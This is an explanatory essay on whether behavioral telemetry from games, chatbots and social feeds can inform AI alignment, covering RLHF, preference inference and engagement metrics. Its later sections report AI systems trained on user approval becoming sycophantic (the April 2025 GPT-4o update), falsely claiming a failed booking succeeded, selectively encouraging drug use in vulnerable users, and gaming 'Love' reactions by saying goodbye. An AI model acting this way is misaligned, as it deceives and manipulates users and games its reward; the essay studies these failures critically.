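# Privately Held Behavioral Telemetry and AI Alignment Research

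## What is behavioral telemetry, and why would alignment researchers want it?

Behavioral telemetry is data that software automatically records about what its users do, such as moves, clicks, purchases, messages and session times. A log is a stored, time-ordered set of these records. Video games, phone apps, social platforms and AI chatbots all produce logs. The company that collects a log, called the data holder, controls who may use it, and most data holders do not share their logs.

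Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people want, or ought to want, from it. This requires evidence about what people want, much of which now comes from paid workers who compare AI answers. Logs seem like an obvious supplement because they cover billions of people playing, buying, arguing or asking for help for their own reasons, without a researcher present. How useful they are depends on what they contain, so it helps to look at a few rows.

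### What a log contains

Here are some made-up rows from a game log. The fields follow a real dataset for PowerWash Simulator, a game about hosing dirt off buildings and vehicles. *An intensive longitudinal dataset of in-game player behaviour and well-being* (Vuorre, Magnusson and colleagues, 2023) released that dataset to the public.

| Time | Player | Event | Detail | Posture | Position | Level progress |
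|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19:42:07.315 | a91f | subtask completed | window frame | crouching | 12.4, 1.7, 30.2 | 80% |
| 19:42:31.902 | a91f | subtask completed | drainpipe | standing | 14.0, 1.7, 30.9 | 81% |
| 19:44:50.118 | a91f | item purchased | wide nozzle | – | – | – |
| 19:45:02.660 | a91f | exited game | – | – | – | – |

The time is precise to the millisecond, and a code replaces the player's name. The event column gives the action that triggered the row, and the other columns describe the character on the screen at that moment. In the real dataset, each time a player finished a small job, such as cleaning a window frame, the game saved nine variables, including the washer and nozzle in use. That one event produced more than 14 million rows from 10,432 players.

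The log shows that player a91f bought a nozzle and quit twelve seconds later, but it doesn't record motive, mood or who is holding the mouse. The player may have been disappointed with the nozzle, gone to dinner, or given the computer back to a sister, in which case the next hour of rows under a91f would describe the sister. To measure mood, Vuorre and colleagues had to ask players about it, so their version of the game interrupted play up to six times an hour with questions such as "How are you feeling right now?"

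Records of how long people play can't replace asking them about their experience. Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being*, matched the Nintendo play records of 703 American adults to surveys and found no sign that people who played more over the previous two weeks felt better or worse, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small effect. Well-being was associated with players' own view of whether gaming helped or hurt the rest of their lives, which the study measured with a draft questionnaire that had not yet been validated.

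A chatbot log has different fields. These rows are also made up, but their fields follow the public dataset behind *WildChat* (2024), a project that gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for their transcripts.

| Started | Model | Address code | Location | Browser language | Turns | Opening request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March, 18:51 | GPT-4o-mini | 7c2e | Victoria, Australia | English | 6 | Make an email to a landlord firmer |
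| 4 March, 19:07 | GPT-4o-mini | 7c2e | Victoria, Australia | English | 1 | How much notice must a tenant give? |
| 4 March, 19:09 | GPT-4o-mini | 7c2e | Victoria, Australia | Vietnamese | 3 | A bedtime story about a crab |

The address code replaces an internet address, and the same address always yields the same code. The real dataset also holds the full text of every conversation and, according to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), labels for toxic and redacted content. The records time each reply to the second, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), but users gave no ratings. So the conversation about notice periods may have ended after one turn because the answer was perfect or because it was useless.

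The crab story looks like the work of somebody else in the household, but nothing in the dataset can confirm or rule that out. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) counts each address code as one user after excluding 3,099 codes that looked like shared networks. This removed some 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total, and the paper still urges caution about its user-level results. One person can also appear under several addresses, since *WildChat* reports that some people's addresses changed in the middle of a conversation.

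### Who holds the logs

Game publishers hold logs like the first table, and so do the firms that supply their tools. Unity, whose software underlies a large share of mobile games, collects telemetry from them. Clip-sharing services such as Medal hold videos that players record of their own games. The AI company General Intuition uses these videos to train its models. Social platforms hold records of posts, follows and clicks, and AI companies hold users' conversations with their models.

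The usual figures for the scale of game telemetry come from two short white papers. *The 6th Wave* (Drachen and Zendle, 2023) puts the number of players at four billion and their output at petabytes of telemetry a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Drachen and Zendle write that a typical big commercial game generates thousands of behavioral measurements on each of its users, who may number in the hundreds of millions. Its companion, *The Rise of Game Data* (Zendle and Drachen, 2023), adds an estimate of a trillion hours of play a year. That is about 21 minutes a day for every person on Earth, not the 35 printed in the paper. Both papers promote wider use of game data and neither shows how its totals were calculated, so the figures are useful only as orders of magnitude. Drachen and Zendle do concede, against their own interest, that data science can tell a company what players do,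 but that finding out why takes research with the players themselves. They also estimate that data scientists in the industry outnumber those in universities by as much as 500 to 1.

Behavioral datasets are seldom both large and detailed. *Cross-cultural patterns in mobile playtime* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) compares countries using data from Unity, probably the largest game dataset that researchers not employed by the data holder have described. The dataset covers 118 billion hours of play in more than two million games over one year. Each row gives a user code, a country, a game and the day's total playing time. The same person gets a new code in each game, so there are more than 52 billion user codes. Researchers can use the data to work out how long people in Norway play, but not to see what any one player did within a game or to follow that player from game to game. The PowerWash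 data record play in detail as fine as a single window frame, but they cover only 11,080 volunteers in one game.

### How AI systems learn from human judgments

The standard method for training a chatbot to respond as people want is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual three stages. First, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each request and answer a single score. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly. Because this last stage relies on the reward model's scores instead of direct human judgments, it also trains the chatbot toward any mistakes the reward model has learned about what people like.

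The reward model's number has a definite meaning. One widely used version, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets out, is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers. The chance that a person prefers A is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73 percent, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would change nothing. Comparisons alone can therefore show that A is better than B, but not whether either is good.

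*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) points out that a comparison also records that one answer is better but not why. Ghafouri and colleagues have a more basic worry, that raters often have no real preference and produce one because the task demands it. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. They don't want to abandon the method, and they accept that raters' choices probably reflect real preferences when one answer is plainly better. Their worry applies to contested, value-laden questions, which matter most for alignment.

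Logs might fill some of the gaps, starting with the lack of personal stakes. A rater gets paid whichever answer wins, whereas a player who buys the wrong nozzle bears a small loss, having wasted credit that took time to earn.

Telemetry can also follow users over time. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) criticizes the use of raters who make static judgments outside any natural conversation, and gives the example of a request for help with drawing every day. A rater picks the better-looking plan but never has to use it. A log that runs for months could show whether the person who asked came back to talk about their drawings or dropped the subject.

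Raters also work alone, while much of what people want involves other people who want things too. In multiplayer games, players persuade allies, anticipate rivals, and decide whether to trust strangers. But the available data on such interactions is patchy. WildChat contains conversations between one person and one model, and Vuorre and colleagues turned off multiplayer mode in their research version of PowerWash Simulator.

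Logs could also help test whether ratings reflect genuine preferences, a use that gets less attention. Ghafouri and colleagues list several marks of a genuine preference, one of which is that it predicts what the person chooses. A dataset of ratings usually doesn't include the person's later choices, but joining it to a log would add them.

Companies already show ordinary users two answers and record which one they click, which produces data halfway between a rating and a log. *Users as Annotators* (2025) observes that these clicks are plentiful but have no quality control, and proposes a statistical method for estimating how attentive each user was. A deeper problem with clicks of every kind is that what people choose can differ from what they want.

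### Where the idea came from

On 21 April 2020, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong posted *Databases of human behaviour and preferences?* (Armstrong, 2020) on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field. He wanted data for testing ideas about how to deduce what people prefer. He set modest conditions: the data should cover more than a thousand real humans making "non-trivial decisions in not-too-complicated circumstances."

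People replied by proposing Minecraft recordings, chess, eBay auctions, online poker, dating sites, elections and Netflix choices. Charlie Steiner argued against games with a score, calling a score a dull stand-in for human values. Steiner suggested games of taste instead, such as building a house in The Sims, but conceded that the number of possible actions might be a barrier. Gordon Seidoh Worley pointed to a 2018 contest on building a dataset of human values, and added that he had argued in his winning entry that such an approach wouldn't work. Apart from a few public datasets, private companies held most of the large sources on the list (the auction, poker, dating and film records).

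Two years later, a start-up proposed to become a data holder itself. Encultured AI, a for-profit company with a public-benefit mission, planned a platform for AI safety experiments, where researchers inside and outside the company would work directly with real users, with the users' knowledge. The founders first considered paying participants. Encultured AI explained in its next post, in 2022, that they then decided to offer something people would want anyway, and looked for a service whose users wouldn't mind a lot of experiments.

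The company decided against social media, despite its plentiful data, because it wanted to test AI that looks after creatures with bodies, and social media has no good way to represent them. In tutoring, parents and states pay but young people use the product, and the founders feared that rival states would see each other's AI tutors as propaganda machines. Health care was a close contender because it deals with real bodies and few governments fear another country's better medicine, but bureaucracy around privacy law made the data too hard to get. That left video games, which draw crowds and can simulate bodies. Because players pay only for what they find fun, the founders also expected commercial success and good data to go together.

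In its announcement, Encultured AI imagined using the game as a test bed by letting an experimental AI join the players. If the AI ruined their fun, by wrecking what they had built or harming the game's culture, it probably shouldn't run on its own in the real world either. The company hoped to later challenge the top labs to have their AI play "in a way that humans end up endorsing."

A commenter on the plan doubted the premise about fun, because game companies have an incentive to make their games "as addicting as possible" without provoking a backlash. This seems right, and if compulsive play makes games profitable, the log of a successful game is weak evidence of what its players value. The test bed is less affected, because it depends on whether players endorse the AI's conduct, and the company could ask them. Another commenter wondered why anyone would build a game from scratch when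 Minecraft and Terraria already had players and were easy to modify.

The company has since moved to the runner-up, health care. MATS's *Andrew Critch*, a profile of the cofounder and chief executive on the site of a training program for AI safety researchers, lists Encultured AI as now doing business as HealthcareAgents. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch argues for strengthening industries that serve humans and have nothing to offer machines. He includes entertainment among them but favors health care. The new business gathers a patient's medical records, researches a health question and helps the patient prepare for a doctor's appointment. It doesn't train AI on sensitive patient data, and patients can delete their records afterward. The original plan to generate human data for safety research has no obvious place in this business.

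### Three uses for the same records

Armstrong and Encultured AI wanted different things from human data, and treating them as the same causes a lot of confusion. Armstrong wanted to learn what people value, using their behavior as evidence to produce some account of their preferences, perhaps a reward model. Encultured AI mainly wanted to check how an AI behaves around people. In that case the evidence is the AI's behavior, and humans provide the setting and judge that behavior. A company that searches its chatbot's logs for bad advice is doing the same kind of check on a system already in use.

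Training more capable AI is another use of telemetry, separate from alignment research. A model can learn to play from recordings of skilled players without anyone finding out what those players cared about, and the result may be a stronger system that is no better aligned. In practice the two uses overlap. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains chatbots directly on the messages that users send after each answer, both to improve alignment in general and to fit the model to each user. A follow-up such as "no, shorter" carries information about what that person wants, and it can also help the model become more capable.

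Companies' own terms also mix the purposes. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced a setting that lets the company train on users' conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic said that agreeing would help it detect harmful uses such as scams and improve future models' coding, analysis and reasoning, and a single choice covers both purposes. Users who agree also let Anthropic keep new and resumed chats for five years, compared with 30 days for users who decline.

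## Can people's preferences be read from what they do?

Getting from a choice to a preference takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that they tend to pick what they value more, with some error. To express this, take the reward-model formula, replace the scores with U_A and U_B (how much a person values each option), and add a number b:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−b(U_A − U_B))

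Here b measures how reliably a person's choices match what they value. At b = 0, the person picks at random. When b is large, they almost always pick the option they value more, and when b is negative, they tend to pick the one they value less.

Suppose a player can buy either a wide nozzle (A) or a long one (B), and buys the wide one 73 percent of the time. Solving the formula gives b(U_A − U_B) ≈ 1. The purchases determine that product but not its two factors, so each of these explanations fits them equally well:

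| b | U_A − U_B | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The player clearly prefers the wide nozzle but chooses carelessly |
| 2 | 0.5 | The player mildly prefers the wide nozzle and chooses with more care |
| −1 | −1 | The player prefers the long nozzle and usually buys the wrong one |

A million more purchases would make the 73 percent more exact and still leave all three rows standing.

For one person who always chooses with the same care, it doesn't matter whether b is 1 or 2, because the units of value are arbitrary. But a careful player with a mild taste and a careless player with a strong one can leave identical records, so an AI that had to divide something between them couldn't tell who cared more. Getting the sign of b wrong is worse, because an assistant would then buy the nozzle the player doesn't want.

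### From single choices to sequences

A log mostly records sequences of actions, and an action may be worth taking only because of what it leads to. A player who walks away from a half-clean van may be going to get a better nozzle. Inverse reinforcement learning extends the choice model to such sequences. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the machine searches for behavior that earns a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behavior and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

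According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), one version has mostly replaced earlier ones. It makes the chance of choosing a whole course of action proportional to e^(b × its total reward). With only two courses of action, this reduces to the formula above.

Inferring a reward function is attractive because the function can carry over to new situations. A machine that copies a player's moves will clean the van the way the player did, mistakes included, whereas one that infers that the player wants a clean van could find a faster way to clean it, or move on to a boat.

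### Separating values from mistakes

Longer sequences don't remove the ambiguity in the nozzle example. Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is everything that turns wants into actions, including skill, bias and error. (In the choice formula, U is the reward and b is a very crude planner.) They proved that every possible reward function is compatible with the person's behavior, even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, which is far more than any log contains. This is because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behavior anyway.

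Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of the paper showing why choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists do elsewhere, fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation. By that measure, some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. One is that the person wants nothing and acts as they do regardless. Another is that the person wants to do exactly what they do, and so never makes a mistake. These explanations need little more than a description of the behavior, which every explanation has to contain in some form.

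A sensible account of a person would need a lot more, such as an explanation of why irrelevant numbers sway people's bids more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this part informally and label it a conjecture. They do prove that, for any reasonable programming language, reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the original. The b = −1 row in the table is a small example. Simplicity therefore gives no reason to reject the idea that a person wants the opposite of what they seem to want.

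Nobody seriously believes that players of a cleaning game want the vans to be dirty, but ruling this out requires an assumption about people that doesn't come from observing them. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. People constantly judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and they often agree, so they presumably share many such assumptions. The practical problem is choosing which ones to build into a machine.

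Assuming that b is positive rules out the perverse reading. That assumption is surely right for nozzles but poor for compulsive behavior, where a person repeats a choice they regret. The formula also treats errors as random, whereas people often repeat the same errors, so an observer who assumes random error will mistake a steady bias for a preference. Researchers can instead model a particular bias, such as impatience, and estimate it together with the preferences, though how well this works depends on which biases they include.

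Games can also help an observer infer people's preferences. If a player is trying to win, the goal is known, and comparing the player's moves with good moves shows how that player errs. If people make similar errors in choices where the goal is unknown, the observer could account for those errors when inferring what they want.

The most obvious way to get extra data is to ask people what they want. Strictly, their answers are also behavior, so the proof covers them too. But the answers become useful on the assumption that people usually mean what they say, which is easier to accept than most assumptions about clicks.

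### The options a person didn't take

All of this assumes that the observer knows which options the person had, but many logs record only the one chosen. With more than two options, the model divides e^(bU) for the chosen option by the sum of e^(bU) over every option on offer, so a missing option distorts the estimate. If the shop sold only the wide nozzle, buying it isn't evidence that the customer prefers it to other nozzles.

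*Rushes* (Xu, Leandro and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft dataset of 44,226 decisions by 8,167 people playing six branching stories written by GPT-4o. The players came from Xbox Insiders, a program whose members try out unreleased features, and were not paid. At each turning point, a player chose what should happen next from a few options, usually four. The log records all the options, which one the player chose, the time taken and the story so far. Developers can turn each four-way choice into three comparisons for training a reward model, with the chosen option ranked above each of the others.

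Xu and colleagues then tested how well various methods could predict players' later choices from earlier ones.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Guess at random | 25.4% |
| GPT-5, given the story and options | 30.9% |
| GPT-5, given the player's history as well | 34.2% |
| Always pick the most popular option | 36.4% |
| Matrix factorization, which looks for patterns across users' choices | 37.7% |

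The 2025 model GPT-5 did worse than a popularity rule that treats every player alike. Matrix factorization beat that rule by 1.3 percentage points, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence of personal taste. The evidence is thin, because the lead is small and the popularity rule did slightly better among players who tried two or more games.

Players' preferences also carried over poorly from one game to another. The accuracy of matrix factorization fell from 39 percent with history in the same game to 29 percent when a player's only history came from other games. If choices in a science-fiction story are a weak guide to choices in a mystery, they're presumably a weaker guide to what someone wants from a tax adviser. Rushes is useful mainly as a model of what to record, though its published list of fields omits each option's position on the screen.

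Recording the options people were shown doesn't by itself correct for the fact that somebody else picked them. Suppose a social media feed shows a user 90 posts about politics and 10 about gardening, and the user opens 30 of the political posts and 5 of the gardening ones. Counting clicks suggests that the user prefers politics. Dividing clicks by the number of posts shown suggests the opposite, since the user opened a third of the political posts and half of the gardening posts. If the company ranks by click counts, the next feed will have even less gardening.

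Defaults cause similar trouble. When the next video starts automatically, viewers have to act to stop it, so the minutes watched partly measure inertia. Feedback buttons have the opposite problem, because pressing one takes effort and most people don't bother. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that a missing click therefore doesn't necessarily mean the user disliked the answer, and that some answers are more likely than others to get a reaction of any kind. They propose a statistical correction and report that it produces accurate reward models on standard tests.

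### When more use means less benefit

Even a complete record of a freely made choice can mislead if the person regrets it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will move it out of reach.

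They turn this into a model of someone scrolling through a feed. The user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each item hooks the impulsive self with probability p, in which case the user goes on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. An item gives the reflective self an average value v and costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it but still take up time. For a user who visits at all, this gives

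expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both lines, the term with q covers the items that the reflective self wanted and the term with p covers the extra ones.

For example, let v = 2 and W = 1. A user with q = 0.9 and p = 0 looks at ten items on average, wants all of them, and gains 10 units of value. A user with q = 0.8 and p = 5/6 also looks at ten items on average but wants only five. The five unwanted items cancel the gain from the others, so the total benefit is zero. A platform that measures only session length can't tell these users apart.

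Suppose the platform gradually raises p, making its content harder to put down. Sessions get longer while the benefit shrinks. Just past p = 5/6, the benefit turns negative and the reflective self, which decides whether to visit, stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to quitting cold turkey. The platform would see engagement climb and then drop to zero.

The platform in this model tries to make its users happy but fails because it treats use as a sign of happiness. Better incentives alone wouldn't fix that, and neither would simply avoiding content that is hard to put down. Kleinberg and colleagues also work through a case where content that is harder to put down is more valuable, so engagement and benefit rise together up to a point.

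The model shows how people's behavior can differ from their preferences, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. It also treats the reflective self's wishes as the person's real ones, a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind. Someone who sees nothing wrong with an evening of silly videos would judge the person's preferences differently. If the assumption holds, though, data holders should give more weight to the decision to open an app than to the minutes spent in it. Even that decision is an imperfect guide to preferences, because outside the model people also open apps out of habit.

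### What Twitter users said about their feeds

The best measurements of this gap come from Twitter, now called X. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

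Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, reposts and lingering. Compared with the chronological feed, it selected tweets whose writers seemed angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations (the typical spread of scores in the chronological feed). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Reading these tweets left people feeling worse about their political opponents.

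Participants rated tweets in the ranked feed slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets clearly lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. So time spent and stated preference roughly agreed overall but disagreed about politics.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed by re-sorting each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answers. This feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward opponents stayed about the same. A feed that gives people what they say they want may therefore shelter them from disagreement, though with only twenty tweets to choose from, the test couldn't show whether people would have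 welcomed more civil opponents.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and the study captured only one moment. The chronological feed also reflects the algorithm's influence as well as users' own choices, since people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them.

A follow-up suggests that some kinds of engagement are much better evidence of people's preferences than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American X users in autumn 2024 about their basic values, such as tradition, caring and achievement, and compared the answers with the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts that people followed matched their stated values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The posts that the algorithm promoted from among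 these had a slightly negative correlation with those values, at −0.15.

Likes and reposts matched people's stated values, but replies matched them much less well and, for Democrats, went slightly against them, perhaps because people reply to posts that annoy them. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If the algorithm counts angry replies as signs of interest, it will show people more posts that anger them. Epstein and colleagues present this loop as a possible explanation for the mismatch between promoted posts and people's values, but it still needs a causal test, and their engagement data came from only 149 people. A replication found a small positive match between promoted posts and Republicans' values, so the mismatch is better established for Democrats.

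### The trouble with asking

Surveys have faults too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which question order changed the values people reported. Xu and colleagues cite *LiteraryTaste*, a 2025 creative writing study in which people's survey answers often did not predict which texts they chose.

People can also be wrong about their own experience. Participants in the study by Epstein and colleagues thought, on average, that X promoted posts in line with their values, but the measured relationship was the opposite. Researchers using the Open Play dataset have also compared players' self-reported playtime with telemetry.

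Behavior can also add detail that people wouldn't think to report. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) had 59 paid online workers ask chatbots questions while software tracked their mouse movements and, through their webcams, where they looked. A reward model using only the text of the answers predicted people's preferences with 55 percent accuracy. Using the mouse and eye data raised this to 64 percent. That's a real gain, but the group was small and many users would refuse this kind of recording.

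Which evidence to trust depends on the question. People's past clicks probably predict their future clicks better than a questionnaire does, but finding out whether they were glad they clicked requires asking them.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI found that training a chatbot on its users' approval can make it sycophantic. An update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which finished rolling out on 25 April, made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

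OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made a model more sycophantic. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the mixture of signals used in training. OpenAI considered the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI didn't say how much each change contributed, so the episode doesn't show that thumbs-up ratings alone make a model sycophantic.

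The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the model, while some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and launched it, which the company later called "the wrong call." The trial had judged the model by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It therefore relied partly on the same signal that training had just begun to reward, so a model that had learned to collect approval would naturally pass.

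On Sunday night, two days after the rollout, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This resembles the potato chip problem. A rating records how an answer felt when the user read it, and flattery tends to get good ratings. The delusional conversations that researchers have since found in chatbot logs are a far more serious case.

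### What models learn from approval

The risk was known before the update. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on ratings from users simulated by other language models. When an attempt to book a ticket failed, the chatbot learned to claim that it had succeeded, because users who heard about the error gave bad ratings. In a therapy setting, some simulated users rewarded encouragement of drug use or violence. Even when only 2 percent of users did this, the chatbot learned to identify them from hints in their background and encourage the behavior, while giving everyone else sound advice.

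Common tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change. Real users may give different ratings than simulated users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their setups was unrealistic. But the result for the 2 percent means that a model's good behavior toward the average user is weak evidence that it behaves well toward everyone.

Meta has run a similar experiment on real people. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of the company's chatbot partly on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to messages. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. The team chose this signal partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later, so hearts were to some extent a proxy for engagement. A model trained to predict hearts was good at forecasting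 how new versions of the chatbot would do. Across ten versions, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the observed change in hearts.

Training the chatbot to earn hearts worked too, at a price.

| Version | Change in "Love" reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained on hearts | – | – | 0.7% |
| Moderate weight on hearts | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
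| Heavy weight on hearts | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. In some conversations, the heavily trained version said goodbye turn after turn to users who hadn't finished. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the method maintained helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16 percent loss. They regard the moderate version as the better compromise.

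Users also say what they think in their next message, but these replies have proved hard to use, partly because it is difficult to decide what counts as feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi read 34 WildChat conversations closely and found feedback in roughly nine out of ten of the users' follow-up messages, but *WildReward* (2026) reports that about 82 percent of 10,000 follow-ups from the same dataset express none. The results probably differ mainly because Liu and colleagues count rephrasing a request or asking for missing information as a complaint, while *WildReward* looks for explicit feedback.

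Users' praise and complaints can also be misleading. In LMSYS, a log of people trying out anonymous models, Liu and colleagues found users praising a chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused. *WildReward* describes users complaining about a correct refusal. When Liu and colleagues trained models on answers rewritten to address users' complaints, the models did better on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

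The most careful test so far found that people favor agreeable answers, but much of that preference appeared where the user was right, so they may not simply be rewarding flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human comparisons and separated claims that deserved agreement from claims that didn't. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which paid workers produced, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5 percent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 percent of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points among volunteers voting on the website Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values across five countries.

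When the user was wrong, the preference for agreeable answers depended on who was judging and how. For mistaken moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it. The Arena voters were picking the answer they liked, which is roughly what ChatGPT users are asked to do with a thumbs-up.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a source of sycophancy that involves no ratings. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, with no further training. OpenAI had similarly reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse.

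## What have game logs shown about how people coordinate, and how AI differs?

People coordinate when they fit their actions to one another's to reach a result that none of them could reach alone. This is hard to study in offices or families, where nobody records everything people do and there is rarely a final score. Multiplayer games are easier to study because everyone plays by the same known rules, the software records each action and the situation in which it happened, and most matches have a winner.

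Players also tend not to notice the recording, so it is unlikely to change how they behave. Szell and Thurner (2009) made this argument in *Measuring social dynamics in a massive multiplayer online game*, using their own science-fiction trading game, Pardus, which had over 300,000 registered players. They had records of practically everything those players did over three years, whereas a classic experiment on group life that they cite followed 17 students for several weeks.

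Another advantage of game logs is that many games use automatic matchmaking, which assigns strangers to teams from the players of similar skill who are waiting at that moment. When people choose their own teammates, as they usually do with friends and colleagues, a successful group may work well together or may just consist of strong people who picked each other. Matchmaking isn't fully random, but it is close enough that researchers can treat millions of matches as small experiments.

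Some of the data is public. *Beyond Play* (Elbert, Stein and Flath, 2025) reviews 61 publications that use data from competitive games, and recommends such data as an alternative to the records that companies are reluctant to share.

### Finding the team players in Age of Empires 2

Age of Empires 2 is a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and attack each other, either one against one or in teams of two to four. In *What Drives Team Success?*, Elbert, Kosse and colleagues (2025) studied whether some people improve a team by more than their own skill would explain. They used data on about 3.8 million ranked matches from a public statistics website, centered on 14,000 players who each played at least 100 solo and 100 team matches between November 2019 and December 2023.

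They first measured skill using 2.2 million solo matches, where teammates could not affect the result. One measure was the player's Elo rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses. The other was how many effective commands the player gave per minute.

Next, Elbert and colleagues took 811,914 team matches and predicted each team's chance of winning from the gap between the two teams in solo skill and in experience, for example with the map. They then subtracted that chance from the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. If a team had a 40 percent chance, each member gets 0.6 points for a win and −0.4 for a loss. Over many matches with changing teammates, luck and other people's contributions should cancel out. They call a player whose average stays above zero a team player. They ignored the averages of anyone with fewer than 25 matches as too noisy, which left 23 percent of the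 players.

Finally, they tested these averages on a new set of team matches of the same size. When a team's lead over its opponents on this measure was one standard deviation larger, its odds of winning were 54 percent higher. For two otherwise equal teams, that raises the chance of winning from 50 percent to about 61 percent. Solo skill and experience still mattered more, since a lead of the same relative size there would raise the chance to about 70 percent.

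Having played with teammates before made almost no difference by itself, but team players helped most in teams whose members had often played together. As team size increased from two players to four, solo skill predicted the result less strongly and the presence of team players predicted it more strongly, as one would expect if bigger groups have more to coordinate.

The study gives good evidence that some players persistently help their teams, but it can't show how. The log doesn't measure social skill, and "team player" is a name for whatever the solo measures miss. That could be patience and clear communication, knowledge of tactics that only work in team matches, or an outdated solo rating for someone who now mostly plays in teams. Friends playing together is a less likely explanation, because the leftover scores looked much the same in matches where all the players were strangers.

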